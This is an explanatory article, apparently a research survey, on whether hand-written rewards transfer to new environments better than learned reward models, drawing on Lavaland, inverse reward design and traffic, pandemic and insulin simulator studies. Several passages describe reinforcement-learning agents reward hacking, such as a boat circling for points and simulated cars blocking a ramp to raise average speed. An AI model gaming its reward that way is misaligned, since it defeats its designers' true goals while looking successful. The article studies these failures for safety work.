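# Do hand-written rewards transfer to new environments better than learned reward models?

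## What it means for a reward to transfer

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers can write the reward as a rule, a formula or a piece of code. This is an *explicit reward*, even if a language model writes the code. Designers can also gather demonstrations, comparisons or labels from people and fit a function to them, usually a neural network, called a *learned reward model*. They check either kind of reward in one setting and then rely on it in others, where it may no longer lead to the behaviour they wanted.

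Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. The building, with its corridors, lifts and people, is the *environment*. At every step the environment is in some *state* s (where the robot stands, how much charge it has, whether it holds a parcel), the robot takes an *action* a, and the *dynamics* of the environment fix the probability of each next state s′. A *policy*, written π, gives the robot's choice of action in each state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to every step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

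G(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, dynamics, starting conditions, discount and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

The building's managers want the robot to deliver parcels undamaged to the right people without tripping anyone. This is the *true objective*. Their engineer writes a simpler *proxy reward*, the quantity that training actually increases: +10 when the parcel comes within a metre of the right desk, and −0.01 for every second that passes. It leaves out the people in the corridor, which does no harm in an empty test building. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a car joining a motorway gets +1 for an action that brings its speed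 closer to that of the neighbouring car near the junction and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This rewards the car for matching the traffic's speed but not for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind.

*Reward transfer* means that an agent can optimise the unchanged reward in a new setting and still end up serving the true objective.

### From a formula to a neural network

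Rewards range from explicit to learned. The most explicit kind is a formula over exact state variables, such as the parcel coordinates that a simulator keeps in memory. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that track how far a robot has got with a task. It finds that explicit formulas work very well where the relevant variables are available, which is mostly in simulators and rooms full of sensors. In an ordinary room, the variables are noisy, incomplete or missing.

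Much practical work therefore falls in between, with a correct rule applied to the output of a fallible perception system. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines a *reward machine* as a small automaton that gives rewards as it moves between its states, based on simple propositions such as "the parcel is on board". A separate *labelling function* determines which propositions are true from what happens in the environment. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining task in which the agent must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. If the agent mistakes a cheaper ore for gold, it heads for the depot and fails, even though the rule is correct. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, treat such noise as normal outside simulators. Their method learns the automaton from noisy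 labels and performed about as well as baselines with handcrafted machines, so the rule can also be learned from data.

A fully learned reward is a neural network that takes in raw video or text and returns a score, without needing a list of variables. However, its score can change with the camera angle, the robot's body or the objects' appearance, none of which would affect a formula over exact coordinates.

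### Four changes a reward may face

An *environment shift* is a difference between the environment where people designed or fitted a reward and the one where an agent uses it. The dynamics may change, for example because the floors are wet or building work closes a corridor. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with three states to show how a shift can expose an existing error in a learned reward. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the reward looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

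Learned rewards are prone to transfer failures because behaviour in one environment leaves much of the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many different reward functions can fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. For example, demonstrations from one building don't constrain the reward for a move that is impossible there, but new dynamics may make that move possible. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a related result for *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations assumed to be near-optimal. Within its framework, transfer to arbitrary new dynamics cannot be guaranteed, though transfer to new starting states is trivial to guarantee.

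A new setting may also contain situations nobody anticipated, such as a glass door, a guide dog or a parcel that must stay upright. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses the example of a kitchen where an expert demonstrates baking a cake. If two rewards lead to the same cake in that kitchen, it does not matter there which one the agent has. A different kitchen offers new options, and the two rewards may disagree about those. Hand-written rewards have the same weakness, since designers often choose one by watching what it does in the training environment. The textbook case is an agent that encounters a type of terrain the reward's author never listed.

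The learner can change while the environment stays the same. An agent with a larger network, a better algorithm or a longer training run may find behaviour that a weaker agent missed. With a better arm controller, the delivery robot might discover that throwing parcels at desks is quicker than carrying them. Raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective is called *reward hacking*. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race.

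Finally, the policy produces new inputs for the reward to score. A network fitted to videos of ordinary deliveries scores ordinary deliveries sensibly, but training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score, which may look nothing like the fitting data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards give unreliable values outside the data on which they were learned. Researchers track the drift with the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They most often use it to compare a trained policy's outputs with those of its starting policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) applies it more directly, comparing the behaviour seen while fitting the reward with the behaviour seen while training on it. A formula over exact state has no fitting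 data to drift away from, but a rule that relies on a learned perception system is still exposed to drift because the perception system was fitted to data.

### Freezing the reward and training again

*Policy transfer* means that the robot's trained behaviour still serves the true objective when copied into a second building without further training. In reward transfer, the robot keeps only the reward and uses it to learn a new policy in the second building. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, argue that rewards should transfer better than policies, because a little more noise in the dynamics can make an old policy useless while the reward still correctly describes the agent's goal.

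Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, measured both kinds of transfer in one experiment and found that whether the reward or the policy transferred better depended on the learning method. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target point. They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, then widened the cube to 0.55 metres. Their own method, BC-IRL, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it copies the expert's actions. New policies trained on its reward succeeded 76% of the time on the wide cube, compared with 48% for its old policy, used unchanged. For AIRL, an older method that trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, the figures were 34% and 38%. In plots from a simpler navigation task, BC-IRL's reward rose towards the goal from every direction. AIRL's was high along the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere,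 so it gave almost no guidance to a new policy that started off those paths. Despite the idealised guarantee about starting states, changing only the starting points and targets was enough to make AIRL's reward transfer poorly.

An agent trained on a correct reward may still learn the wrong goal, and we can't distinguish that failure from a bad reward by testing the old policy.

The main test of reward transfer removes the old policy from the picture. The experimenter freezes the reward, trains a fresh policy on it from random starting weights in the new setting, and scores that policy on the true objective or on whatever measure stands in for it. The usual score is *regret*, the return, counted under the true reward R, that one loses by following the policy trained on the substitute R̂ instead of the best policy:

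regret = G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂).

Some rewards, such as a check on a mathematical answer, only accept or reject an answer. For these, *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the reward accepts.

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) applies this test to an explicit reward. A language model wrote one reward program for a family of team combat games, working from three scenarios. Urgun then froze the program and trained new teams on two scenarios withheld from the language model. With ten units against eleven, the teams won 96.1% of battles, compared with 27.3% under the game's default reward. With random unit types and positions, they won 83.6%, compared with 74.6%. Teams trained with a second program, which the same language model wrote under a simpler procedure, won 87.6% of the ten-against-eleven battles but only 70.8% of the random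 ones, less than under the default. The same reward can therefore help in one new scenario and hurt in a similar one, so a single success is weak evidence that a reward transfers. Urgun also ran each search for a reward only once, so it is unclear how much the results depended on luck, and included no learned reward model in the comparison.

The test can err in both directions, as Gleave and colleagues point out. It can make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. In the navigation task of Szot and colleagues, policies trained on AIRL's reward ended at an average distance of 0.53 from the goal after 5 million steps, and 0.08 after 15 million. The test can also miss the error in a bad reward if the test setting never exposes it, as with the three states A, B and C. Gleave and colleagues proposed to skip the training and compare two reward functions directly.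 Their distance, EPIC, first cancels any *potential shaping*, which guides learning by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for some function Φ of the state, without changing the best policies. It then measures how well the two rewards correlate over a broad set of steps. A small distance puts an upper limit on regret, even under untested dynamics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* objects that EPIC queries learned rewards on physically impossible steps, where their values mean little. *STARC* (2023) objects that EPIC's limit does not bound the loss relative to the total reward available. Retraining remains the usual test, but its results cover only the settings that researchers have tried.

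### When the yardstick is itself a hand-written reward

Both EPIC and regret need a true reward to compare against. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that this is awkward, because people turn to reward learning when they cannot write the true reward down. Benchmarks avoid the problem by treating a hand-written rule as the true reward. In the arm experiment, success meant ending within 0.1 metres of the target; in Urgun's combat games, it meant eliminating the enemy with at least one ally alive. The hand-written reward is then correct by construction, and a learned reward can at best match it as a statement of the goal. Such a study measures how well learning recovers a correct rule, but it provides little evidence about whether people write correct rules in the first place, which anyone choosing between the two kinds of reward also needs to know.

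A policy can still learn faster from a learned reward than from the true one, as *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) reports for its transferred reward. Szot and colleagues compared their learned reward with two hand-coded ones on a navigation task with an obstacle. The learned reward did better than a sparse reward given only for reaching the goal, under which the policy never got closer, and worse than a dense reward given for every reduction in distance. These are differences in how much guidance a reward gives along the way, and a reward that gives plenty of guidance can lead a policy to the wrong goal.

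Benchmarks may also make learned rewards look better than they are. Shah and colleagues point out that in many Atari games an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward from the game, tend to score well. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent given a constant reward, which carries no information about the task, reached about a third of expert performance because the robot earns points just for staying upright.

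A benchmark's own reward can also be a poor measure of whether a robot has done the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared the scores of several benchmarks with human ratings of task success. The correlation was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks, but 0.36 on the assistive-care tasks of Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well. In Assistax, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people did the rating, and both co-wrote the paper, but a failure like hopping backwards is easy to judge.

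Alternatively, people can judge the behaviour. Shah and colleagues built their competition around Minecraft tasks that have an English description but no reward, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Judges watch two agents and choose the better one. This avoids the circularity, but Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, needed 273 hours of human labour for 3,049 comparisons, which helps explain why most studies of transfer use a rule instead.

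### The case for rules and the case for models

The argument for explicit rewards is that a rule keeps its meaning wherever its inputs keep theirs. A penalty of 0.01 per second is the same in every building, and an engineer who doubts the rule can read and change it. But hand-written rewards typically leave things out. Milani and colleagues argue for learned rewards because designers who write a reward must list in advance every outcome and constraint that matters, and they rarely manage it. A model fitted to human judgements of deliveries might give a low score to a robot that blocks a wheelchair, even if nobody wrote a rule about wheelchairs.

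Whether a learned reward model transfers depends on what it picked up from its data. According to *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), learned robot rewards often fail in new environments because the model learns accidental correlations in the demonstrations instead of the person's intent. Some models transfer better than others. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reused several trained reward models, unchanged, on robot tasks with new positions, new camera viewpoints and new objects. The established models failed badly, while the study's own model, FLORA, reached high success rates on all three.

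## Lavaland: a hand-written reward meets unforeseen terrain

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built a small simulated world called Lavaland to study how a robot behaves on terrain that its reward's designer did not foresee. The designer, Alice, programs a robot to cross a grid to a target, one square at a time. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The test maps also contain lava. The robot keeps Alice's reward but plans a new route on every test map, so the experiment tests whether the reward transfers.

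### A missing penalty and a broken correlation

Alice's reward is a weighted sum. A vector φ(ξ) counts the features of a route ξ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses, and a vector w gives each feature a weight:

R(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ).

Suppose Alice sets +10 for the target, −1 for each dirt square and −3 for each grass square. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over five squares of dirt, or take a short cut over one square of dirt and two of grass. The dirt route earns 10 − 5 = 5 and the short cut earns 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so the robot stays on the dirt, as Alice wants. On the test map, the two grass squares are lava. Alice gave lava no weight, so the short cut now earns 10 − 1 = 9 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a *negative side effect*, where the robot does damage because the reward leaves out something that matters.

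In the second kind of failure, the robot has two sensors, each of which labels squares as dirt, grass or target. Their labels always match on the training maps, so Alice can safely base her reward on the first sensor alone. But the first sensor labels lava as target, while the second labels it as grass. If a lava square is closer than the real target, the robot heads for the lava and collects the full reward.

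Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a model of reward hacking and compare it to the CoastRunners boat. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* reports that the boat scored on average 20% more than human players. The parallel is loose, because the boat's own behaviour broke the link between points and winning, whereas in Lavaland new terrain breaks the link between the sensors.

### Treating the reward as evidence

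The proposed remedy is to stop treating Alice's weights as a definition of what she wants and use them as evidence about it. *Inverse reward design* starts from the proxy weights w̃ and the training world M̃, and infers a probability distribution over the true weights w*. (IRL makes a similar inference from demonstrations.) It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training world, as judged by the true weights:

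P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. She picks one at random when β is zero and nearly always picks one of the best when β is high. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for w* by multiplying this likelihood by the candidate's prior probability.

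Suppose Alice chooses between two proxies, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and β is 1. If her true grass weight is −3, the dirt route is worth 5 to her and the grass route 3, so she picks the dirt proxy with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88. If her true grass weight is −1, the grass route is worth 7 and the dirt route still 5, and the probability drops to e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁷) ≈ 0.12. So her choice of the dirt proxy is good evidence that she dislikes grass.

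The same calculation leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before. Neither training route crosses lava, so the true lava weight, L, adds nothing to the reward for either. With a grass weight of −3, the probability that Alice picks the dirt proxy is 0.88 whether L is −100, 0, +5 or any other value. Reading her reward literally would instead fix the lava weight at zero. The sensor weights are ambiguous in the same way, because a weight of 10 on the first sensor's target reading, 10 on the second's or 5 on each would all produce the same training behaviour.

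Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. It also needs a cautious way of planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from the inferred distribution and choose the route with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

Suppose the sampled lava weights are −5, 0 and +5. The short cut then earns −1, 9 or 19, and the dirt route earns 5 every time. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −1 with 5 and takes the dirt. Averaging over the samples amounts to planning with a single mean reward, which values the short cut at 9, so a robot that averaged would drive into the lava. Some sampled weights rely on the second sensor, which reads lava as grass, so worst-case planning also makes the robot prefer a target that both sensors recognise.

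To plan for the worst case, the robot must compare each sampled reward with a reference, such as the value of its starting position or of its training behaviour, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. It can pick the worst weights once for the whole route or, more cautiously, separately at every step. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison on the same two kinds of failure, picking the worst weights at every step and using training behaviour as the reference worked best. They think this reference worked well because the training and test maps were similar, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

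### Four versions of the experiment

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot's route touched lava. They compared a literal robot, which maximised the proxy, with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning.

Exact inference would require solving a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written, so "Inverse Reward Design" tried two approximations. One sampled possible proxies. The other treated the robot's training behaviour as if it were β expert demonstrations and applied IRL.

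| Condition | What the reward takes in | Where the proxy comes from | What happens at lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Exact indicators for dirt, grass, target and lava | Weights drawn at random | Training gives no information about the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Six indicators, three from each of two sensors | Weights drawn at random | The sensors disagree |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava indicator | Linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target | The score is arbitrary |
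| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass | Lava gets one of the three familiar labels |

The paper plots the results as bars without printed percentages, on a scale that runs to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the last two. In the first two, robots using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot, under both kinds of failure. The results were similar with raw observations, although nothing in the robot's inputs was labelled as lava. With classifier features, every method did much worse.

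No human designers took part in the experiment. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and chose the values themselves in the other two. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward omits lava, but not how often real designers make such omissions.

### Did the rule fail, or the perception beneath it?

In the side-effects condition the fault lies with the rule. The robot perceives lava perfectly and the reward gives it an unsuitable weight.

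The classifier condition is harder to diagnose. Adding a lava penalty to the rule would change nothing, because the classifier never outputs "lava". Retraining the classifier to recognise lava would not be enough, because the rule has no weight for the new label. Both parts omit lava because Alice did not think of it when she wrote the rule or gathered the examples.

The raw-observation reward is a small learned reward model rather than a hand-written one, because the researchers fitted it to labelled examples. It scores lava by extrapolating from terrain that looks different. Lavaland therefore compares a learned reward with an explicit rule applied to a learned classifier, although the researchers did not set out to make this comparison. Both are based on the same three values, +1, +0.1 and −0.2, and the literal robot did worse with the rule.

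Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the classifier must label each square before the reward scores it, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square as a target. If a map has five lava squares and the classifier mistakes each for a target 10% of the time, the chance that it mislabels at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A regression can instead give an unfamiliar square a middling score. This is one result on synthetic terrain, whose appearance the researchers drew from bell-shaped distributions, so it is weak evidence about learned rewards in general. But the rule's failure has the same cause as the mistaken ore in the mining task.

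The classifier also hurt inverse reward design. The robot planned its training routes on classified terrain, but the inference looked for a linear reward over the raw numbers, and classification is not linear. The method also needs features that can at least roughly express the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would represent what Alice wants.

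### Would a careful author have listed lava?

It is fair to call Alice careless in the side-effects condition, because the robot had a lava indicator, and a weight of −100 on it would have made the short cut in the example worth −191. In the last two conditions, she would have needed both to remember lava and to have examples of it to train on. She would have had to do the same for every other hazard the robot might meet.

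*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly". Someone who thinks a careful author can write the reward exactly could reject that assumption. Watching people write rewards gives better evidence.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked 30 people recruited online to set reward weights with sliders for five grid maps. In a second study, 60 people set weights for a simulated robot arm, based on its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. The researchers showed participants the exact path they wanted in each environment, so nobody had to guess the goal. Participants worked in two ways. In *joint design*, they looked for one set of weights that worked in all the environments together, where a change that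 fixes one environment can break another. In *independent design*, they wrote a separate reward for each environment. The researchers then treated every reward as evidence and multiplied the likelihoods:

P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w*) × P(w̃₁ | w*, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w*, M̃ₙ).

Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret in environments that participants had not seen. In the grid study, the average ease-of-use rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. Part of the gain might have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. This improved the joint rewards, but independent design still had lower regret.

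People therefore wrote rewards that transferred less well than they could have, even though they had a slider for every relevant feature and could see the right answer. This weakens the case for relying on a careful author, who has to choose good weights as well as remember every hazard. But the studies do not test forgotten hazards. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the inferred rewards, which offers no protection against unfamiliar terrain, as in the example above.

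Follow-up studies, each with 80 people, found that independent design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two or all five, it did about as well as joint design. Independent design saved time with five maps but not significantly with three, seven or nine, although its regret was lower in all four cases. Maps on which only a few weight settings produced the right path took longer to design for, but the resulting rewards did better on new maps, because few wrong rewards could have produced the same path.

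Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting a reward in context makes its author's job easier, because the reward only has to be right for one setting instead of every possible one. The choice of settings then matters a great deal, and in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the computer make it by looking for the environment in which the designer's next reward should remove the most uncertainty about the true one. For example, a map with a short cut through lava can distinguish a lava weight of −5 from one of +5, which a map without lava cannot, because the designer must write a reward that sends the robot either through the lava or around it.

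He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane, with a reward built from six features. In tests with simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than picking traffic scenes at random or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful scenes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward caused a crash.

They also ran the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' rewards led to fewer violations of seven checks, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards written with the other ways of choosing scenes. Several of the scenes the experts rated as the worst failures passed all seven checks, for instance because the car narrowly missed another vehicle, so a list of forbidden outcomes would not have caught them.

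Such a search can only find hazards that its supply of environments contains, so someone has to put lava, or something like it, into the simulator. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet after deployment. A designer who discovers a missing feature along the way can add it, and the method reinterprets all her earlier rewards with the new feature included.

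A careful designer can also be wrong about how the world works. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the approach assumes the designer implicitly knows the true reward. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) disputes that a single true reward always exists. In its example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch.

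The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would still work despite the mix-up, because the robot would work out which switch leads there. This gives someone writing a rule a reason to reward results instead of the steps expected to produce them.

### What caution costs

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things whether or not they are dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. In the example, if the strange terrain were really worth +5 a square, the short cut would earn 19, but the cautious robot would earn only 5. When the robot measures each reward against its starting position, high uncertainty can keep it from moving at all. Avoiding the unfamiliar is tolerable when 5% of the map is new, but the robot might do very little in a building where most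 things are new.

The obvious solution is to ask the designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential. Mechergui and Sreedharan built an algorithm that asks whether the robot should visit or avoid particular states. They tested it on five kinds of gridworld in which the designer was slightly wrong about the map. It needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task and grid size. By design, any plan it returns meets the designer's expectations.

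A version of inverse reward design that asked no questions violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison overstates the new algorithm's advantage, because Mechergui and Sreedharan replaced the probabilistic inference in inverse reward design with fixed rewards and penalties. Their algorithm was also given the designer's mistaken beliefs about the map, which a real robot would have to learn.

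The more recent *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the hand-written reward itself. In a safety gridworld, its method did better than other repair methods even when the original reward penalised places it should not have.

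## Traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators: hand-written rewards under stronger learners

In Lavaland, new terrain exposed what a designer had left out of a reward. A stronger learner can expose such gaps even in a familiar environment. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this by training agents of different strengths on each of nine faulty hand-written rewards. They scored the agents on a second hand-written reward, which represented the true objective.

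### Nine faulty rewards

The experiments used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulator, each day it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river.

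The proxies had three kinds of fault. A *misweighted* proxy contains the right terms but gives one too much or too little weight. An *ontological* error replaces one quantity with another meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed for average commute time. A *scope* error measures the quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

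| Simulator | Kind of fault | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
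| Pandemic | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. Three of the four ontological errors did harm, compared with one of the four misweightings. The researchers chose the faults and their severity, so these counts do not measure how often engineers' own rewards fail.

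Pan and colleagues also strengthened the agents in three other ways. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on the proxy that gives movement too little weight. True reward rose at first and then fell, although this proxy had done no harm in the experiment with larger networks. In traffic, they let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely. In the pandemic simulator, they increased random testing, which gave the agent more accurate information about infections. In both the traffic and pandemic experiments, true reward fell while proxy reward stayed about the same, so a designer who monitored only the proxy would have missed the decline.

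### Why the car stops on the ramp

In one traffic task, autonomous cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars travel at 22 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, so the average speed is (20 × 25 + 0)/21, or about 23.8, and stopping earns more proxy reward. Suppose also that each commute is one kilometre long and the simulation ends after 300 seconds. If the ramp car merges, every commute takes about 45 seconds. If it stops, 20 cars take 40 seconds and the ramp car is still waiting at the end,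 so the average commute is at least (20 × 40 + 300)/21, or about 52 seconds. A stopped car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount, because its speed can't fall below 0, but it adds to the average commute for as long as it waits.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden switch in behaviour a *phase transition*. The switch may be sudden because there are few intermediate behaviours between merging and blocking, so an agent that discovers blocking changes its behaviour completely. Engineers who extrapolate from small agents to larger ones would get no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

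In the pandemic simulator, the proxy that ignored political cost led larger agents to impose restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed strain. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules without a visible emergency may cause unrest.

The glucose case is more debatable. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents' treatment was worse by that measure. Pan and colleagues justify using cost as the true objective on the grounds that some patients cannot afford the safest treatment. Many doctors, though, would presumably prefer the larger agents' treatment.

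Greater capability sometimes helped. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored higher. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

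### Why a faulty proxy looks sound at first

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true objective, a check that a careful designer might make. They measured it over 30 runs of each agent, early in training and again when the agent's proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually strongly positive, even for proxies that later led to harm. It was lower at the second measurement but still high.

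Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, which represents the behaviour a designer has in mind, such as ordinary human driving. A function R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two are positively correlated over the steps that the base policy takes:

E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ ] = r > 0,

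where σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. The definition lets R̃ be badly wrong on steps that the base policy rarely or never takes, and those are the steps a stronger learner may discover. It covers learned rewards as well, with the policy that produced the fitting data as the base.

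In the merging task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between the rewards based on speed and commute time under a standard model of human driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the same task. The results are compatible because Pan and colleagues compared totals over whole runs of agents in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared single steps of human-like driving. A designer thinking of ordinary traffic would see the positive correlation.

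Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward as the new policy moves away from the base policy. They prove that with a suitable penalty, the optimised quantity is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. They recommend measuring the distance by the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it picks, which worked better in their experiments. The penalty makes a flawed reward safer by limiting how far the learner can move from the base policy, so it works best when that policy is already good.

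### Rewards tuned to one learner

Designers usually see a reward's effects through only one learner. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and asked each paper's authors how they had designed the reward. They received descriptions for eight papers, all of which had used trial and error. The designers wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

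Knox and colleagues warn that tuning a reward through trial runs can fit it to the algorithm and to the length of those runs. They suspect that designers usually train for longer after choosing a reward, which would make the final agent a stronger learner than any they used for tuning.

The penalty for a crash shows how this could happen. If it is large, a beginner that crashes often may learn never to move. A designer who watches the beginner therefore has a reason to make the penalty small, possibly far too small for a competent driver. Of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues could check, seven scored a drive that crashes halfway above leaving the car parked. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward scored driving below staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate of how safely a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives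 in the United States, although one was for a racing game. They propose writing down the true penalty separately and raising the training penalty towards it as the agent improves.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a reward's success depends on the learner. It uses a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

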